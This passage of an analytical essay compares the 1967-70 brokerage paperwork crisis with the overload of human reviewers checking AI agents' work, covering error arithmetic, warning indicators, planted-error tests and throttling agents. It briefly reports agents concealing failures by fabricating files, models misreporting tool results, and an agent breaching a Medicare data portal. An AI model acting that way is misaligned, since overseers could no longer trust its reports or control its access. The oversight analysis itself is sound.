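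Patent offices also provide some of the best evidence of how time pressure affects checking. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. Naito cites research showing that they then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Newly promoted examiners are presumably at least as skilled as before, so lack of time is the most likely explanation. The errors lean toward approval. One reason may be that refusing an application takes more work, because the examiner has to write out the grounds. A reviewer who rejects an agent's work likewise has to explain what is wrong and then review the next version.

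A high approval rate alone does not prove that review has become a formality. If 97 of an agent's 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer approves only three fewer than someone who approves everything without reading it. The time reviewers spend is more telling. Before Anthropic introduced an automated code reviewer, only 16 percent of its pull requests received a substantive review, according to company figures reported by Osmani. Some of the others were presumably trivial, but 16 percent is low for a company that warns about the risks of AI.

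Reviewers also know less about the work than they used to. They could ask a colleague why the code was written a certain way, but the person submitting an agent's code may never have read it. Osmani quotes a developer who described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The remark comes from a study of 1,154 posts in online discussions about "AI slop". Those discussions probably attracted people with complaints, but the problem is plausible. In another study Osmani cites, reviewers had abandoned 38 percent of the rejected agent pull requests.

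Osmani thinks better tools can supply the missing context, since agents often write out their reasoning and the software then discards it. An agent could attach a note of what it was trying to do and which alternatives it rejected. Mitchell and colleagues are more doubtful, because agents' accounts of themselves can mislead and an explanation can make people trust a result too much. Experienced developers have trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do. A note would probably save reviewers time, but they would still have to compare it with the code.

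### The argument that oversight wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the shortage of time is not the only problem, because supervising agents also damages the abilities that supervision requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. The failures left to the operator are also likely to be unusual.

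They argue that the harm from AI agents begins with divided attention, as users who keep answering requests while trying to finish their own task fall back on quick habits. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and seeing its answer first makes them less likely to form their own. Over time, users who hand over the work lose practice at it, and beginners may never learn it.

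Decades of research into automation and recent studies of developers provide fairly strong evidence for lapses in attention. The evidence for loss of skill is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with AI differs from reviewing an agent's work, and brain connectivity is not a measure of skill. They also rely on users' own accounts of their difficulties. They call for research on how these abilities decline in different workplaces. That research is needed to show how quickly reviewers of agents lose their skill and whether practice restores it.

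Their slogan may also be wrong about which activity does the damage. Programmers lose practice when they let the agent write the code, and they lose at least as much if they don't review it. Careful review probably preserves some skill, since the reviewer has to work out what the code does. If lack of practice is the cause, people should regularly do some of the work themselves rather than review less.

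Wall Street's experienced clerks kept their skills by processing trades every day, and errors increased largely because firms hired so many people who had never learned the job. With AI agents, even experienced people may lose their skills, and fewer beginners may learn the work and be able to replace them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and a developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval even more likely. Parts of the loop have support. Users prefer flattering models to more critical ones, and agents in experiments have concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. The loop as a whole remains a hypothesis, and it depends on developers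 using approvals without checking whether the approved work was any good.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a complicated task. This reply is convincing for approvals during a task but weaker for finished work, which a reviewer evaluates much like search results. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Learning when to trust a tool means learning which mistakes it makes, and a reviewer who has learned this for one model may have to start again with the next.

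### Whether better agents need less review

There is a good argument that this problem will solve itself, because if agents make fewer mistakes, reviewers have less to catch and careless review does less harm. Whether fewer mistakes will be enough depends on how fast the volume of agent output grows and how reviewers respond.

Let p be the share of items that contain an error and d the share of those errors that reviewers detect. The number of errors that get through is then, as Naito writes it,

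missed errors = V × p × (1 − d)

If d stays the same, the number of missed errors stays constant only if the error rate p falls in proportion to the rise in volume V. If volume quadruples, for example, p has to fall to a quarter of its previous level. But d will not stay the same if reviewers were already working at capacity.

Suppose a team can properly read 1,000 software changes a month and catches 80 percent of the faulty ones it reads. It reads a random selection of any larger number, and faults in the rest go unnoticed. These are invented figures:

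| Situation | Changes a month | Error rate | Faulty | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Four times the volume, a quarter of the error rate | 4,000 | 2.5% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Four times the volume, a sixteenth of the error rate | 4,000 | 0.625% | 25 | 5 | 20 |

In the second case, the agents' error rate is a quarter of what it was and they produce no more faulty changes in total, but four times as many get past review. The error rate has to fall to a sixteenth of its original level before the number of missed faults is back to what it was at the start.

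Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, partly because they check less. This alone seldom cancels out the benefit of better agents, so the optimists are right about companies whose volume of work stays fixed. Suppose the volume stays at 1,000 and the error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent. The team, which caught 80 percent of the faults at the start, would have to catch fewer than 60 percent before more than the original 20 got through. Once the error rate is below 2 percent, fewer than 20 faults would get through even if nobody reviewed anything.

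Better agents reduce reviewers' work only modestly, because a reviewer still has to read a correct change to know that it is correct. Under the back-office rework formula, cutting the share of items returned for rework from 20 to 5 percent reduces the number of reviews by 16 percent. A 19 percent increase in volume would cancel that saving. Even an agent that never made a mistake would offset only a 25 percent increase if people still reviewed everything it produced.

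The error rate may not fall much in practice either, because people give better agents harder work. A model with a time horizon of 27 hours is very reliable on the one-hour tasks that its predecessors failed half the time in March 2025. If its user gives it 27-hour tasks instead, it also fails half the time, and each result takes longer to review. Some errors may become more common. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study which found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made the models more likely to make up software tools or misreport what a tool had returned.

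It also matters whether errors are counted in total or per item. Naito argues that high-risk fields should be judged by the total number of serious failures. That is right for irreversible harms, such as the deletion of a database that has no backup, but too strict for ordinary mistakes. If a bank handles four times as many payments with the same number of errors, it is more useful to its customers and each payment is less likely to go wrong.

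A team may find it hard to tell that its review is slipping, because it can count only the errors it catches. In the table's second case, the agents' true error rate falls to a quarter of its earlier level, but the team goes from catching 80 faults in 1,000 changes to catching 20 in 4,000. The team would conclude from its own records that the agents had become sixteen times as reliable.

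## Early warning signs

Brokerage firms could misread their own records, much as a team reviewing AI agents can think the agents have improved when it is actually missing their faults. Before 1967, regulators judged a firm mainly by its annual audited report and its capital ratio, and both could look acceptable while the firm was losing track of its customers' securities. The New York Stock Exchange had better indicators by 1971, but most were developed during or after the crisis.

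### Annual audits and capital ratios

A firm had 45 days after the annual count of its securities to file the results. If certificates began to go missing a month after the count, people outside the firm might not find out for about a year. Exchange inspectors visited between audits but did not count securities, so they could not detect missing ones or tell whether a firm was keeping its customers' securities separate from its own. The SEC considered these two failings the most important immediate causes of the collapse of many firms.

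Bad records also made audits slower and their results harder to interpret. Blair & Co. filed its 1969 report 28 days late. McDonnell & Co. told the exchange that by June 26, 1969 it had resolved every difference its auditors had found the previous October. But the last complete count had been on April 24, so nobody could tell how many new differences had arisen since.

Between audits, regulators relied on the net capital ratio, which was a broker's debts divided by its liquid net assets, or "net capital". A firm with debts of $20 million and net capital of $1 million had a ratio of 2,000 percent, the maximum allowed. To calculate the ratio, someone had to decide which items in the books were worth what the firm said.

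Francis I. duPont & Company calculated its ratio at the end of November 1968 as 1,756 percent. According to the House staff's *Francis I. duPont & Company*, an exchange examiner calculated eight different ratios for the same date, from 1,568 to 2,475 percent. The result depended on how the examiner treated missing securities, fails to deliver and suspense accounts, which held money and securities that clerks could not immediately identify. The exchange settled on 1,902 percent, just within the limit. A charge for old fails, which took effect the next day, would have raised the ratio to 2,387 percent.

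In May 1969 the exchange stopped deducting the value of missing securities when computing a firm's official ratio. Its staff still calculated the ratio with the deduction but put it in a note. The SEC published both versions for some of the large firms. The last column below is calculated from the two ratios, assuming the firm's debts are the same in both.

| Firm | Official ratio | Ratio after deducting missing securities | Net capital lost through the deduction |
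|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | 928% | 1,008% | 8% |
| Walston | 1,175% | 1,601% | 27% |
| Blair | 1,226% | 4,321% | 72% |
| Hayden, Stone | 1,728% | 9,492% | 82% |
| Goodbody | 1,980% | 45,180% | 96% |

Blair looked about as safe as Walston by the exchange's official ratio, but Blair filed for bankruptcy in September 1970. The exchange had the information that distinguished the two firms but did not include it in the ratio.

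A firm could also improve its ratio by dangerous means, as duPont did when it sold securities whose owners it could not trace and added the money to its capital. DuPont's auditors computed a ratio of 3,242 percent for September 1969, and by late December the firm reported 1,950 percent, mainly because of these sales. At the end of May 1970 the exchange calculated 1,989 percent from the firm's unaudited figures, which left duPont only $67,050 above the required capital. The firm would have been over the limit if the exchange had not allowed it $314,859 for an item called "Other". If the exchange had deducted the missing securities, the ratio would have been 8,455 percent.

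### The exchange's checklist

In February 1971, with trading at record levels, the New York Stock Exchange sent the heads of its member firms a 20-point checklist of things to watch in their back offices. The exchange reproduced the list in its account of the crisis for Congress, with advice that firms try to reduce every item. The items fall into three classes.

The early indicators include the proportions of trades that clerks entered wrongly, cancelled, or did not process the same day. Others concern trades that the two brokers had not yet matched. A manager could know these numbers within a day or so, before a customer or another broker had lost anything.

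Most of the current indicators measure work that is already overdue or unexplained. They include total fails, aged fails, uncollected dividends, and the number of times a day the stock record did not balance. Firms were also supposed to check how often their clerks used suspense accounts to make the day's work balance, and whether anyone resolved the entries.

Suspense accounts could have given an unusually early warning at Hayden, Stone. In May 1966, before the surge in trading, one of the firm's suspense accounts had $8.1 million of unexplained entries on one side and $7.4 million on the other. Offsetting the two totals made the problem look like only $0.7 million. The SEC wanted firms to report the two sides separately, because unexplained receipts do not resolve unexplained payments.

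The confirming indicators include the results of security counts, certificates held by the transfer agent for more than ten days, overtime, computer capacity in use, and customer complaints. Overtime and computer use seem misclassified. They show how much spare capacity an office has left, so both can rise before fails do. In 1968 they would have been little help in identifying the firms in most danger, since long hours were common everywhere.

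### Fails and the two alarm levels

The exchange called fails to deliver the principal barometer of the paperwork problem. It began collecting monthly reports of them in April 1968, eight months after it had first shortened trading hours to help the back offices. These are some of the month-end figures from the New York Stock Exchange:

| Month | Total fails ($ billion) | Aged fails ($ million) | Aged share of total |
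|---|---|---|---|
| April 1968 | 2.67 | 478 | 18% |
| July 1968 | 3.68 | 837 | 23% |
| December 1968 | 4.13 | 650 | 16% |
| August 1969 | 1.40 | 166 | 12% |
| December 1969 | 1.84 | 136 | 7% |

Total fails did not peak until December 1968, but aged fails began to decline after July, so anyone watching only aged fails would have concluded too early that the worst was over. Aged fails declined partly because, in August, the exchange began forcing firms to close their oldest fails. This could reduce the number of aged fails even while clerks were creating new fails faster than before.

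Both figures also came late. If a clerk mishandled a trade on Monday, March 4, 1968, the broker still had until March 11 to deliver, so there was no fail to record before then. The trade would have become an aged fail only after April 10, and the exchange would have seen it counted as one in the report for the end of April, eight weeks after the mistake. The exchange admitted in 1971 that fails data showed a problem several weeks after it had begun, though it still considered the data the best indicator it had.

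In 1969 the exchanges adopted two alarm levels that they could check more often. One was 75,000 transactions a day on the New York and American exchanges combined, which the industry thought it could process without undue difficulty. The other was total fails worth 2.5 days' trading. At the end of 1969 the figures were 59,300 transactions a day and 1.8 days' trading.

An alarm based on share volume would have been less reliable. On December 31, 1969, investors traded 19.4 million shares in 76,865 transactions. On February 2, 1971, they traded a record 22 million shares in about 52,500 transactions, which created about a third less work.

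The danger level of 75,000 transactions a day seems to have been close to the load that overwhelmed the industry in 1968. The New York exchange averaged 50,900 transactions a day in June 1968, the month when the markets began closing one day a week. If it accounted for about two-thirds of the combined transactions then, as it did at the end of 1969, the combined figure was about 78,000. This rough estimate suggests that the industry identified the danger level largely from having already reached it.

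The other alarm level expressed the backlog as a delay. By Little's law, fails worth 2.5 days' trading mean that the average dollar of trading settled about 2.5 days late, counting on-time trades as zero. The real delay was shorter, because one missing certificate could produce several fails. Still, measuring the backlog in days rather than dollars makes it possible to compare busy and quiet periods.

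The reassuring figures at the end of 1969 correctly showed that most firms could now handle current trades. But they did not cover securities that firms had lost in earlier years. They were also industry-wide, so they could look good while particular firms were close to collapse.

### Dividends, complaints and questionnaires

Because fails data came late, the exchange looked for other signs of trouble. It sent examiners into firms to check how they handled dividends, having found that firms with problems there tended to have problems elsewhere. It extended these checks to firms that had reported no special difficulties. The checks were sensible because a dividend that a broker can't collect or match to a customer may point to errors in the broker's own records.

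The SEC called uncollected dividends a reliable indication of a firm's condition and published the proportion that were more than 30 days old at the 1969 audits. Its figures also make it possible to compare these overdue dividends with each firm's net worth:

| Firm | Overdue share of all dividends owed to the firm | Overdue dividends as a share of net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Dempsey-Tegeler | 80% | 50% |
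| Hayden, Stone | 39% | 47% |
| duPont | 75% | 33% |
| Goodbody | 50% | 17% |
| Dean Witter | 68% | 12% |
| Merrill Lynch | 69% | 10% |
| Walston | 68% | 8% |
| E. F. Hutton | 43% | 6% |
| Bache | 13% | 2% |

The overdue share alone is a poor guide. Merrill Lynch was sound but had a much higher share than the unsound Hayden, Stone. The comparison with net worth works better, since the first four firms all collapsed or needed rescuing and the other five survived the crisis. But nine firms is a small sample, and some of the difference arises because the weak firms had so little net worth to begin with.

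Customer complaints had the advantage of not depending on a firm's books. According to *Francis I. duPont & Company*, the SEC urged the exchange to use them as an indicator alongside fails. DuPont received 45,269 complaints in the fourteen months to January 1969. Its active accounts more than tripled during 1968, and complaints rose roughly in line with its business, so its delays in handling them were a clearer sign of trouble than their number. The firm took two to six months just to acknowledge a complaint, and by October 1969 it had more than twice as many unresolved complaints as any other member of the exchange.

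In early 1968 the exchange also introduced the Special Operations Questionnaire, which firms with customer accounts had to file every quarter, or every month if they had problems. Firms had to report how far behind they were with their ledgers, customer accounts, dividends and stock record, and their overtime and complaints.

Dempsey-Tegeler's answers early that year were already alarming. They led the exchange to note long delays in checking the firm's accounts against the supporting records, significant differences between them, and many stock record entries that did not balance. The exchange therefore had timely warning, more than a year before the June 1969 audit showed how many securities were missing.

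The questionnaire was less useful when a firm did not know the answers. DuPont at one time had no idea how many complaints it had received. The SEC said a separate financial questionnaire had similar limits because nobody audited the answers and firms did not have to give the value of their securities.

In February 1971 the exchange added a survey that combined about a dozen answers into an index. The index added up the doubtful items that a firm did not yet have to deduct from its capital and compared the total with the firm's capital above the required minimum. For example, if a firm had $3 million of such items and $1 million of spare capital, losing a third of the items would use up all the spare capital. The same backlog therefore counted for more at a firm with less spare capital.

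### Measuring the review of AI agents

Companies already measure some equivalents for AI agents, mostly in software. Others are only proposals, at least as routine checks on reviewers:

| Measurement | When it shows trouble | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | Early | Measured for code review; proposed for approvals during an agent's task |
| Refusal rate | Early, but hard to interpret | Proposed |
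| Age of unreviewed work | Once a backlog exists | Measured in software as the wait for a first review |
| Share of actions nobody checked | Once review is slipping | Measured for code changes; proposed for agents' other actions |
| Reversals | After faulty work is in use | Partly measured in software, through incidents |
| Known errors planted to test reviewers | Early, if the tests are frequent | Proposed |

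The age of unreviewed work is the closest equivalent to aged fails. Faros AI's figure for the wait before a first review is one measure of this. A company should also track the age of items still waiting, because an average based on finished reviews leaves out items no one has reviewed. If 400 changes are waiting and 160 arrive each day, the backlog is 2.5 days' worth of arrivals. But this measure can be badly misleading when reviewers approve changes without really checking them, because the backlog then disappears.

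The share of work nobody checked helps correct for this if a company does not count every click on "approve" as a check. Anthropic's count of code changes that received a substantive review is more informative than a count of recorded approvals. For agents that send messages or change files outside a code review system, the company would first need a complete log of their actions to know how many it had failed to check.

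Time per approval would be easy to collect, because the software that presents a request can record when the person answers. Many requests take only seconds to judge, so a short time is not necessarily a bad sign. Comparing times across different kinds of request would be more useful. A reviewer who approves reading a file and deleting a database in three seconds each is probably not weighing the consequences.

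The refusal rate is harder to interpret, because a low one does not prove that reviewers have stopped looking. Even a stable rate can mislead if agents start doing riskier work.

A reversal is a decision to undo something a reviewer approved. Reversals are good evidence that review failed, but like fails, they come late. The delay depends on the field. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, that software errors surface quickly because programs can check the output. Checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner, and a long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with. A low rate of reversals is therefore more reassuring for code than for legal advice, where a mistake might not be discovered for years.

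According to Reid and colleagues, one possible failure of systems with several agents is that oversight becomes saturated faster than humans can intervene. In such a system, even a weekly figure could come too late. It would need an alarm that goes off as the queue builds up, and someone with the authority to stop the agents when the alarm sounds.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

None of these measurements directly shows how many errors reviewers miss. A company can estimate this by adding known errors to the queue, without telling reviewers which items contain them, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

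The team in the earlier example can properly read 1,000 software changes a month and catches 80 percent of the faulty ones it reads. Its agents now produce 4,000 changes a month, 100 of them faulty. The team reads a quarter of the changes and catches 20 faulty ones, but it can't tell from its own records that another 80 got through.

Suppose somebody plants 40 more faulty changes at random. The team will read about 10 of these and catch about 8, or 20 percent. If it catches real faults at the same rate, the 20 it found imply that there were about 100 in total:

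estimated real faults = real faults caught ÷ share of planted errors caught = 20 ÷ 0.20 = 100

With 8 caught out of 40, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 36 percent, which puts the number of real faults between about 55 and 220. Even 36 percent is far below the 80 percent the team caught when it could read everything, so the test would show clearly that review had deteriorated. It would take about 1 percent of the team's reading time.

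The main difficulty is making the planted errors realistic. If they are easier to spot than the agents' real mistakes, the test will make reviewers look better than they are. A company could reuse errors that earlier reviewers missed, but these would not include kinds of error nobody has discovered yet. The company also has to keep planted errors from taking effect. If a reviewer approves a fake request to delete customer records, the software must block the deletion.

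Reviewers may become more careful if they know some errors are planted as tests. This extra care makes the tests a less accurate measure of their ordinary work, but it is a benefit if it lasts. Planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert as agents improve and real errors become rare.

### The duty to report trouble

Early warnings are of limited use to outsiders if the company doesn't share them. In July 1971 the SEC adopted Rule 17a-11, which required a broker to notify it immediately by telegraph if its books were not current. According to the SEC, the broker then had 48 hours to send a written report on what it was doing to correct the problem. The broker also had to notify any self-regulatory organization it belonged to. A firm whose net capital ratio rose above 1,200 percent had to file monthly reports until the ratio had stayed below that level for three months in a row.

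After the crisis, the SEC adopted a rule that required a broker to give notice if it could not say what it held and owed, even if no customer had lost anything. A firm might fail to notice that it was behind, or decide not to admit it, so the rule also required an exchange that learned of a missing notice to tell the SEC. Because the rule was not in force from 1967 to 1970, the events of those years cannot show how well it would have worked.

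News of a recent incident involving an AI agent took far longer to reach the government concerned. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A rule like 17a-11 can shorten only the time between a company's discovery of a problem and its report, and the dates do not show how much of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach.

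The two cases also differ in who needed the information. A broker reported on its own books to its own regulators. In the Australian case, the agent had entered somebody else's system, and the owner needed to know in order to check what the agent had seen or changed. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents act across organizational boundaries, failures can arise that no single organization's controls can reach.

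The closest equivalent to Rule 17a-11 would require an AI company to give notice, even if it knew of no harm, whenever it could not account for what its agents had done, for example because part of the log was missing. Lawmakers would have to set the threshold carefully, because small gaps in logs are probably common and someone has to read every notice. The SEC faced this problem too, and in November 1971 it asked Congress to pay for 27 more employees to review the reports brokers sent it.

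## Slowing the flow of new work

When work arrives faster than people can process it, an institution can train more people, which takes months, or hurry its existing staff, which produces more errors. It can also admit less work. Naito argues that an overloaded institution rations access to its reviewers even if it sets no limit, because people wait longer and get a less careful check. In 1967 and 1968 the stock exchanges limited trading for everyone and also restricted the firms in most trouble.

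### Shorter days and weekly closings

At first the exchanges treated the backlog as temporary. According to an appendix to the SEC's *Self-Regulation*, they assumed clerks could clear it with some extra effort and a few free hours. There was no official estimate of how many trades the industry could process, so nobody could calculate how much trading to allow.

The nine shortened days of August 1967 removed 13.5 hours of trading. When fails rose again in January 1968, the markets cut the trading day from five and a half hours to four, beginning January 22. The New York Stock Exchange told firms to keep their offices staffed until at least 7 p.m. It also canceled trading on Lincoln's Birthday but had the clerks work a full day.

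From February 9, brokers had five business days to settle a trade instead of four. The extra day gave clerks a weekend between every trade and its delivery date, but it did not reduce the number of trades. Deliveries on the fifth day, which had previously counted as fails, were now on time.

During about six weeks of shortened trading days, fails to deliver at a sample of 74 firms dropped by 40 percent, and average daily volume dropped by 23 percent. The extra settlement day probably accounts for some of the drop in fails. The exchange went back to full days on March 4. In April, volume averaged 14.8 million shares a day, and the backlog returned.

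The New York and American exchanges and the NASD then voted to close their markets one day a week from June 12, usually on Wednesday. In late September the New York exchange told its members that a five-day week was approaching, but the SEC insisted on waiting until January. Even then the markets opened for only four hours a day. A normal week had 27.5 hours of trading. The one-day closings had reduced that to 22, and the shorter days reduced it slightly further, to 20.

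The exchanges lengthened the trading day in July 1969 and again in September. Before agreeing to the September extension, the SEC had the exchanges promise to restrict trading if volume passed certain levels. By then the industry had some idea of its capacity, and it could agree on a limit before the next surge.

### Where the orders went

A closing reduces the clerks' work only if investors do not place the same orders on another day. Suppose an office can process 100 trades a day, five days a week, and receives 110 on each trading day. With the market open all week, its backlog grows by 50. If the market closes on Wednesday but the clerks still work, the result depends on what happens to Wednesday's 110 orders:

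| Wednesday's orders | Trades in the week | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Investors drop all of them | 440 | Falls by 60 |
| Investors move half to other days | 495 | Falls by 5 |
| Investors move all of them | 550 | Grows by 50 |

The day after the first Wednesday closing, investors traded a record 21.35 million shares. That was 7.35 million more than the average since April, and the excess equaled about half of a normal Wednesday's trading. One over-the-counter dealer told Time that the whole switchboard lit up at once, and the staff pulled out all the cords and started again. Some of those orders had probably waited from the day before, but a single day is weak evidence, especially since trading was already rising.

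In 1968, the exchange was open for 12 percent fewer hours than in 1967, yet investors traded 16 percent more shares, or about a third more per hour. The closings may have prevented a larger increase, but they did not bring trading down to the 1967 level, which had already been too much for many firms.

### What the monthly figures show

The New York exchange's monthly statistics allow a rough test of the closings. The test is rough because the trade figures cover only trades on the exchange, while the figures for member firms' fails also include over-the-counter trades. The number of trading days below is each month's trades divided by the daily average.

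| Month in 1968 | Trading days | Trades | Trades per day | Total fails ($ billion) | Aged fails ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 22 | 1,002,000 | 45,600 | 3.47 | 535 |
| June | 17 | 865,000 | 50,900 | 3.77 | 715 |
| August | 18 | 629,000 | 34,900 | 3.10 | 724 |
| October | 18 | 823,000 | 45,700 | 3.36 | 586 |
| December | 18 | 817,000 | 45,400 | 4.13 | 650 |

From May to August, trades fell by 37 percent, but total fails fell by only 11 percent and aged fails rose by 35 percent. This seems a poor result for such a large cut in new work.

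But the closings caused less than half of that cut. They removed four trading days from August, and the remaining days were 23 percent quieter than the average day in May. In October, when the markets were still closing once a week, the average day was as busy as in May, so investors probably just happened to trade less in August.

The rise in aged fails is also weak evidence against the closings. A fail more than 30 days old at the end of August came from a trade made in July or earlier, so the August figure partly reflects the late-spring rush.

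In December, total fails rose by $850 million, although the number of trades was only 5 percent higher than in November. Compared with May, December had 18 percent fewer trades but 19 percent more fails. The exchange blamed continued high volume, but investors had traded more shares there in May than in December. Over-the-counter trading may account for part of the rise, but after half a year of closings the back offices still could not keep up.

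These figures cannot show how large the backlog would have been without the closings. All the markets closed together, so there is no open market to compare them with. Firms were hiring at the same time, and the exchange tightened its delivery rules from August. The value of fails also depends on share prices and on how many brokers are waiting for the same certificate. The closings did not end the backlog, but they may have kept it from growing faster.

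The exchange's president and the SEC judged these measures differently. Robert Haack, the president, told Congress in February 1969 that firms and the industry had "managed to contain and reduce the paperwork backlog", except for old fails in the over-the-counter market. Fails had indeed dropped since their peak in December. The SEC concluded in 1971 that efforts to control the paperwork, including its own, had "proved of little avail", and attributed part of the later relief to the fall in trading. It also said in the same study that things could have become much worse without the regulators.

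The SEC's verdict is more convincing for 1968, partly because it was also criticizing itself. The exchange has a better case for 1969. From January to August, monthly trades fell by 29 percent and total fails by 58 percent, so clerks were clearing the backlog as well as receiving less new work. Shorter trading days may have helped, but better-trained staff and quieter markets also did.

### Restrictions on single firms

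The exchange also restricted individual firms whose back offices were failing. It usually started by forbidding a firm to open new branches or hire more salespeople. This stopped the firm from growing but did not restrict its existing business.

If that was not enough, the exchange made the firm stop advertising, trading for its own account, underwriting new securities and soliciting over-the-counter orders. In extreme cases it set a quota on orders, barred any order that would bring a new customer asset into the firm, or made the firm sell branches. The exchange reasoned that employees with fewer new trades to process could spend more time correcting errors.

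The SEC obtained similar limits by starting disciplinary proceedings, which it often settled in return for a firm's promise to fix its records. Lehman Brothers, whose stock record had collapsed after a computer conversion, agreed to try to average fewer than 900 transactions a day each week. It also agreed to refuse purchases of shares priced under $5 and to stop seeking new accounts. A much smaller firm, Transmittal Securities, accepted a limit of 75 orders a day and had to report its average to the SEC every week.

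Lehman did repair its records, but with the help of dozens of people from its auditors. The quota limited how many new trades could go wrong while they worked on the old ones. A firm that could not pay for such help would have gained less from a quota and would have lost commissions just when it needed money for repairs.

At the height of the crisis the exchange was restricting 47 firms, and it restricted 105 at one time or another. Fewer than 400 member firms dealt with the public, so the restrictions affected a large part of the industry. By the end of 1969 only 10 firms were still restricted. The exchange took this as a sign of better operations, which it probably was for many firms, but a firm could also leave the list by closing or merging, as many did in those years.

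### Limits for everyone or for the worst cases

The weekly closings treated all firms alike, which was unfair to those that had prepared. A firm that could have processed the extra orders without trouble lost a day's trading because its competitors had neglected their back offices. The closings also helped that firm somewhat, because it depended on those competitors to deliver its customers' shares.

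Restrictions on single firms put more of the burden on the firms responsible. They also made displacement useful, since customers turned away by an overloaded broker might go to one that could cope. But the exchange had to know which firms were in trouble, and for that it relied heavily on the firms' own reports. The exchanges could order a closing without that knowledge, while they were still finding out how bad things were.

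The SEC suggested a compromise in July 1968, when its chairman, Manuel Cohen, asked the exchanges and the NASD to consider barring all firms from advertising to attract orders, opening new branches, or adding salespeople. Investors could still have traded whenever they wanted, but brokers would have stopped encouraging them to trade more. The exchange's own history describes such bans only for firms with problems. A general ban would have addressed the industry's habit of selling more than it could process, but would have done little about investors who were already eager to buy.

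Firms could also limit their own business in ways that were unfair to customers. A small order takes nearly as much paperwork as a large one but earns the broker less commission, so refusing small orders is an easy way to save work. The exchange warned its members not to raise their minimum order sizes unnecessarily.

### Caps on scientific papers and patents

Some institutions now restrict submissions for much the same reasons. Naito reports that in 2026 arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. Its computer science section had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review.

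Like the weekly closings, the monthly cap applies to everybody, and nobody has to judge a paper to enforce it. But it does not limit the total number of submissions. If 1,000 people each submit one paper a month and another 1,000 join them, submissions double without anyone reaching the cap. Five co-authors could also take turns submitting their joint papers and send in ten a month.

The site also has a targeted penalty under which authors who post unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The site requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but warned that it might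 be impossible to police at scale. Finding this evidence takes the same scarce time that the penalty is meant to save. Careless authors can also delete the obvious signs without checking anything else.

Naito proposes limiting the reviewers' hours instead. A patent office might set aside 100 hours a week for review and carry unfinished work over to the next. Reviewers would have no reason to rush, and a long application would use up more of the 100 hours.

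To discourage long applications, the office would give each one a score based on things a computer can count:

score = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a count, such as the number of claims or pages, divided by the median for past applications in the same field. The weights w would come from records of how long reviews took. If all the weights are 1, an application with twice the median number of claims and three times the median number of pages scores 6. Because no factor can fall below 1, an applicant can't make up for too many claims by writing a short description.

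An applicant with a high score or over the allowance could still submit, but a person whose identity the office had verified would have to spend time waiting for each extra application. Naito prefers waiting to a fee because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would shut out many others. A rich company could still hire people to wait, but it would need more of them for each extra application.

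Applicants would certainly try to get around the score. When the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. AI systems make this kind of rewriting much easier. Legal challenges are another obstacle. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007 and withdrew it two years later after a court challenge.

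Even a perfect limit on hours would not shorten the queue. If an office is exactly at capacity and submissions grow by 30 percent a year, then after five years it can review only 27 percent of what arrives. It has to turn away the rest or let applicants wait longer and longer. Halving the growth rate to 15 percent, however, would nearly double how long a given number of extra reviewers could keep up.

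Naito's simulations suggest that the full scheme would delay overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. This estimate depends on assumed growth rates, and in most runs the advantage disappears if the score's effect wears off within about six years. Naito presents the scheme as a way to delay overload, and closing on Wednesdays did at most the same for the exchanges.

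### Pausing agents when reviewers are full

A company that runs its own AI agents has much more control than a stock exchange or a patent office, because it can stop the work at its source. Reid and colleagues recommend that such a company set a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load exceeds its limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

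The company first needs to know how much work its reviewers can handle. Naito suggests comparing daily workloads with error rates and keeping the load below the point where the error rate begins to rise. Since a company can count only the errors it catches, it would also need planted errors or later audits to find that point.

Slowing each agent may not be enough. An agent that takes half an hour per task can finish 16 tasks in eight hours. If the company makes it wait half an hour between tasks, it finishes about eight. But its user can get back to 16 by starting a second agent, so the limit has to apply to the combined work of all the agents that share the same reviewers.

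A team can slow new work by limiting the number of finished items awaiting review. Suppose the team can properly review 80 items a day, and its agents stop starting new tasks whenever 40 items are waiting for review. By Little's law, an item then waits about half a day. Tasks already under way will push the number somewhat above 40, but the backlog cannot keep growing.

This rule has a serious weakness: reviewers can restart the agents by approving items without reading them, and a manager who wants more output may encourage this. Reid and colleagues therefore want companies to track the length of the queue, the time spent on each item, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the time per item or the share of errors caught drops, the company should lower the limit even if no backlog has formed.

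### Lost output and competition

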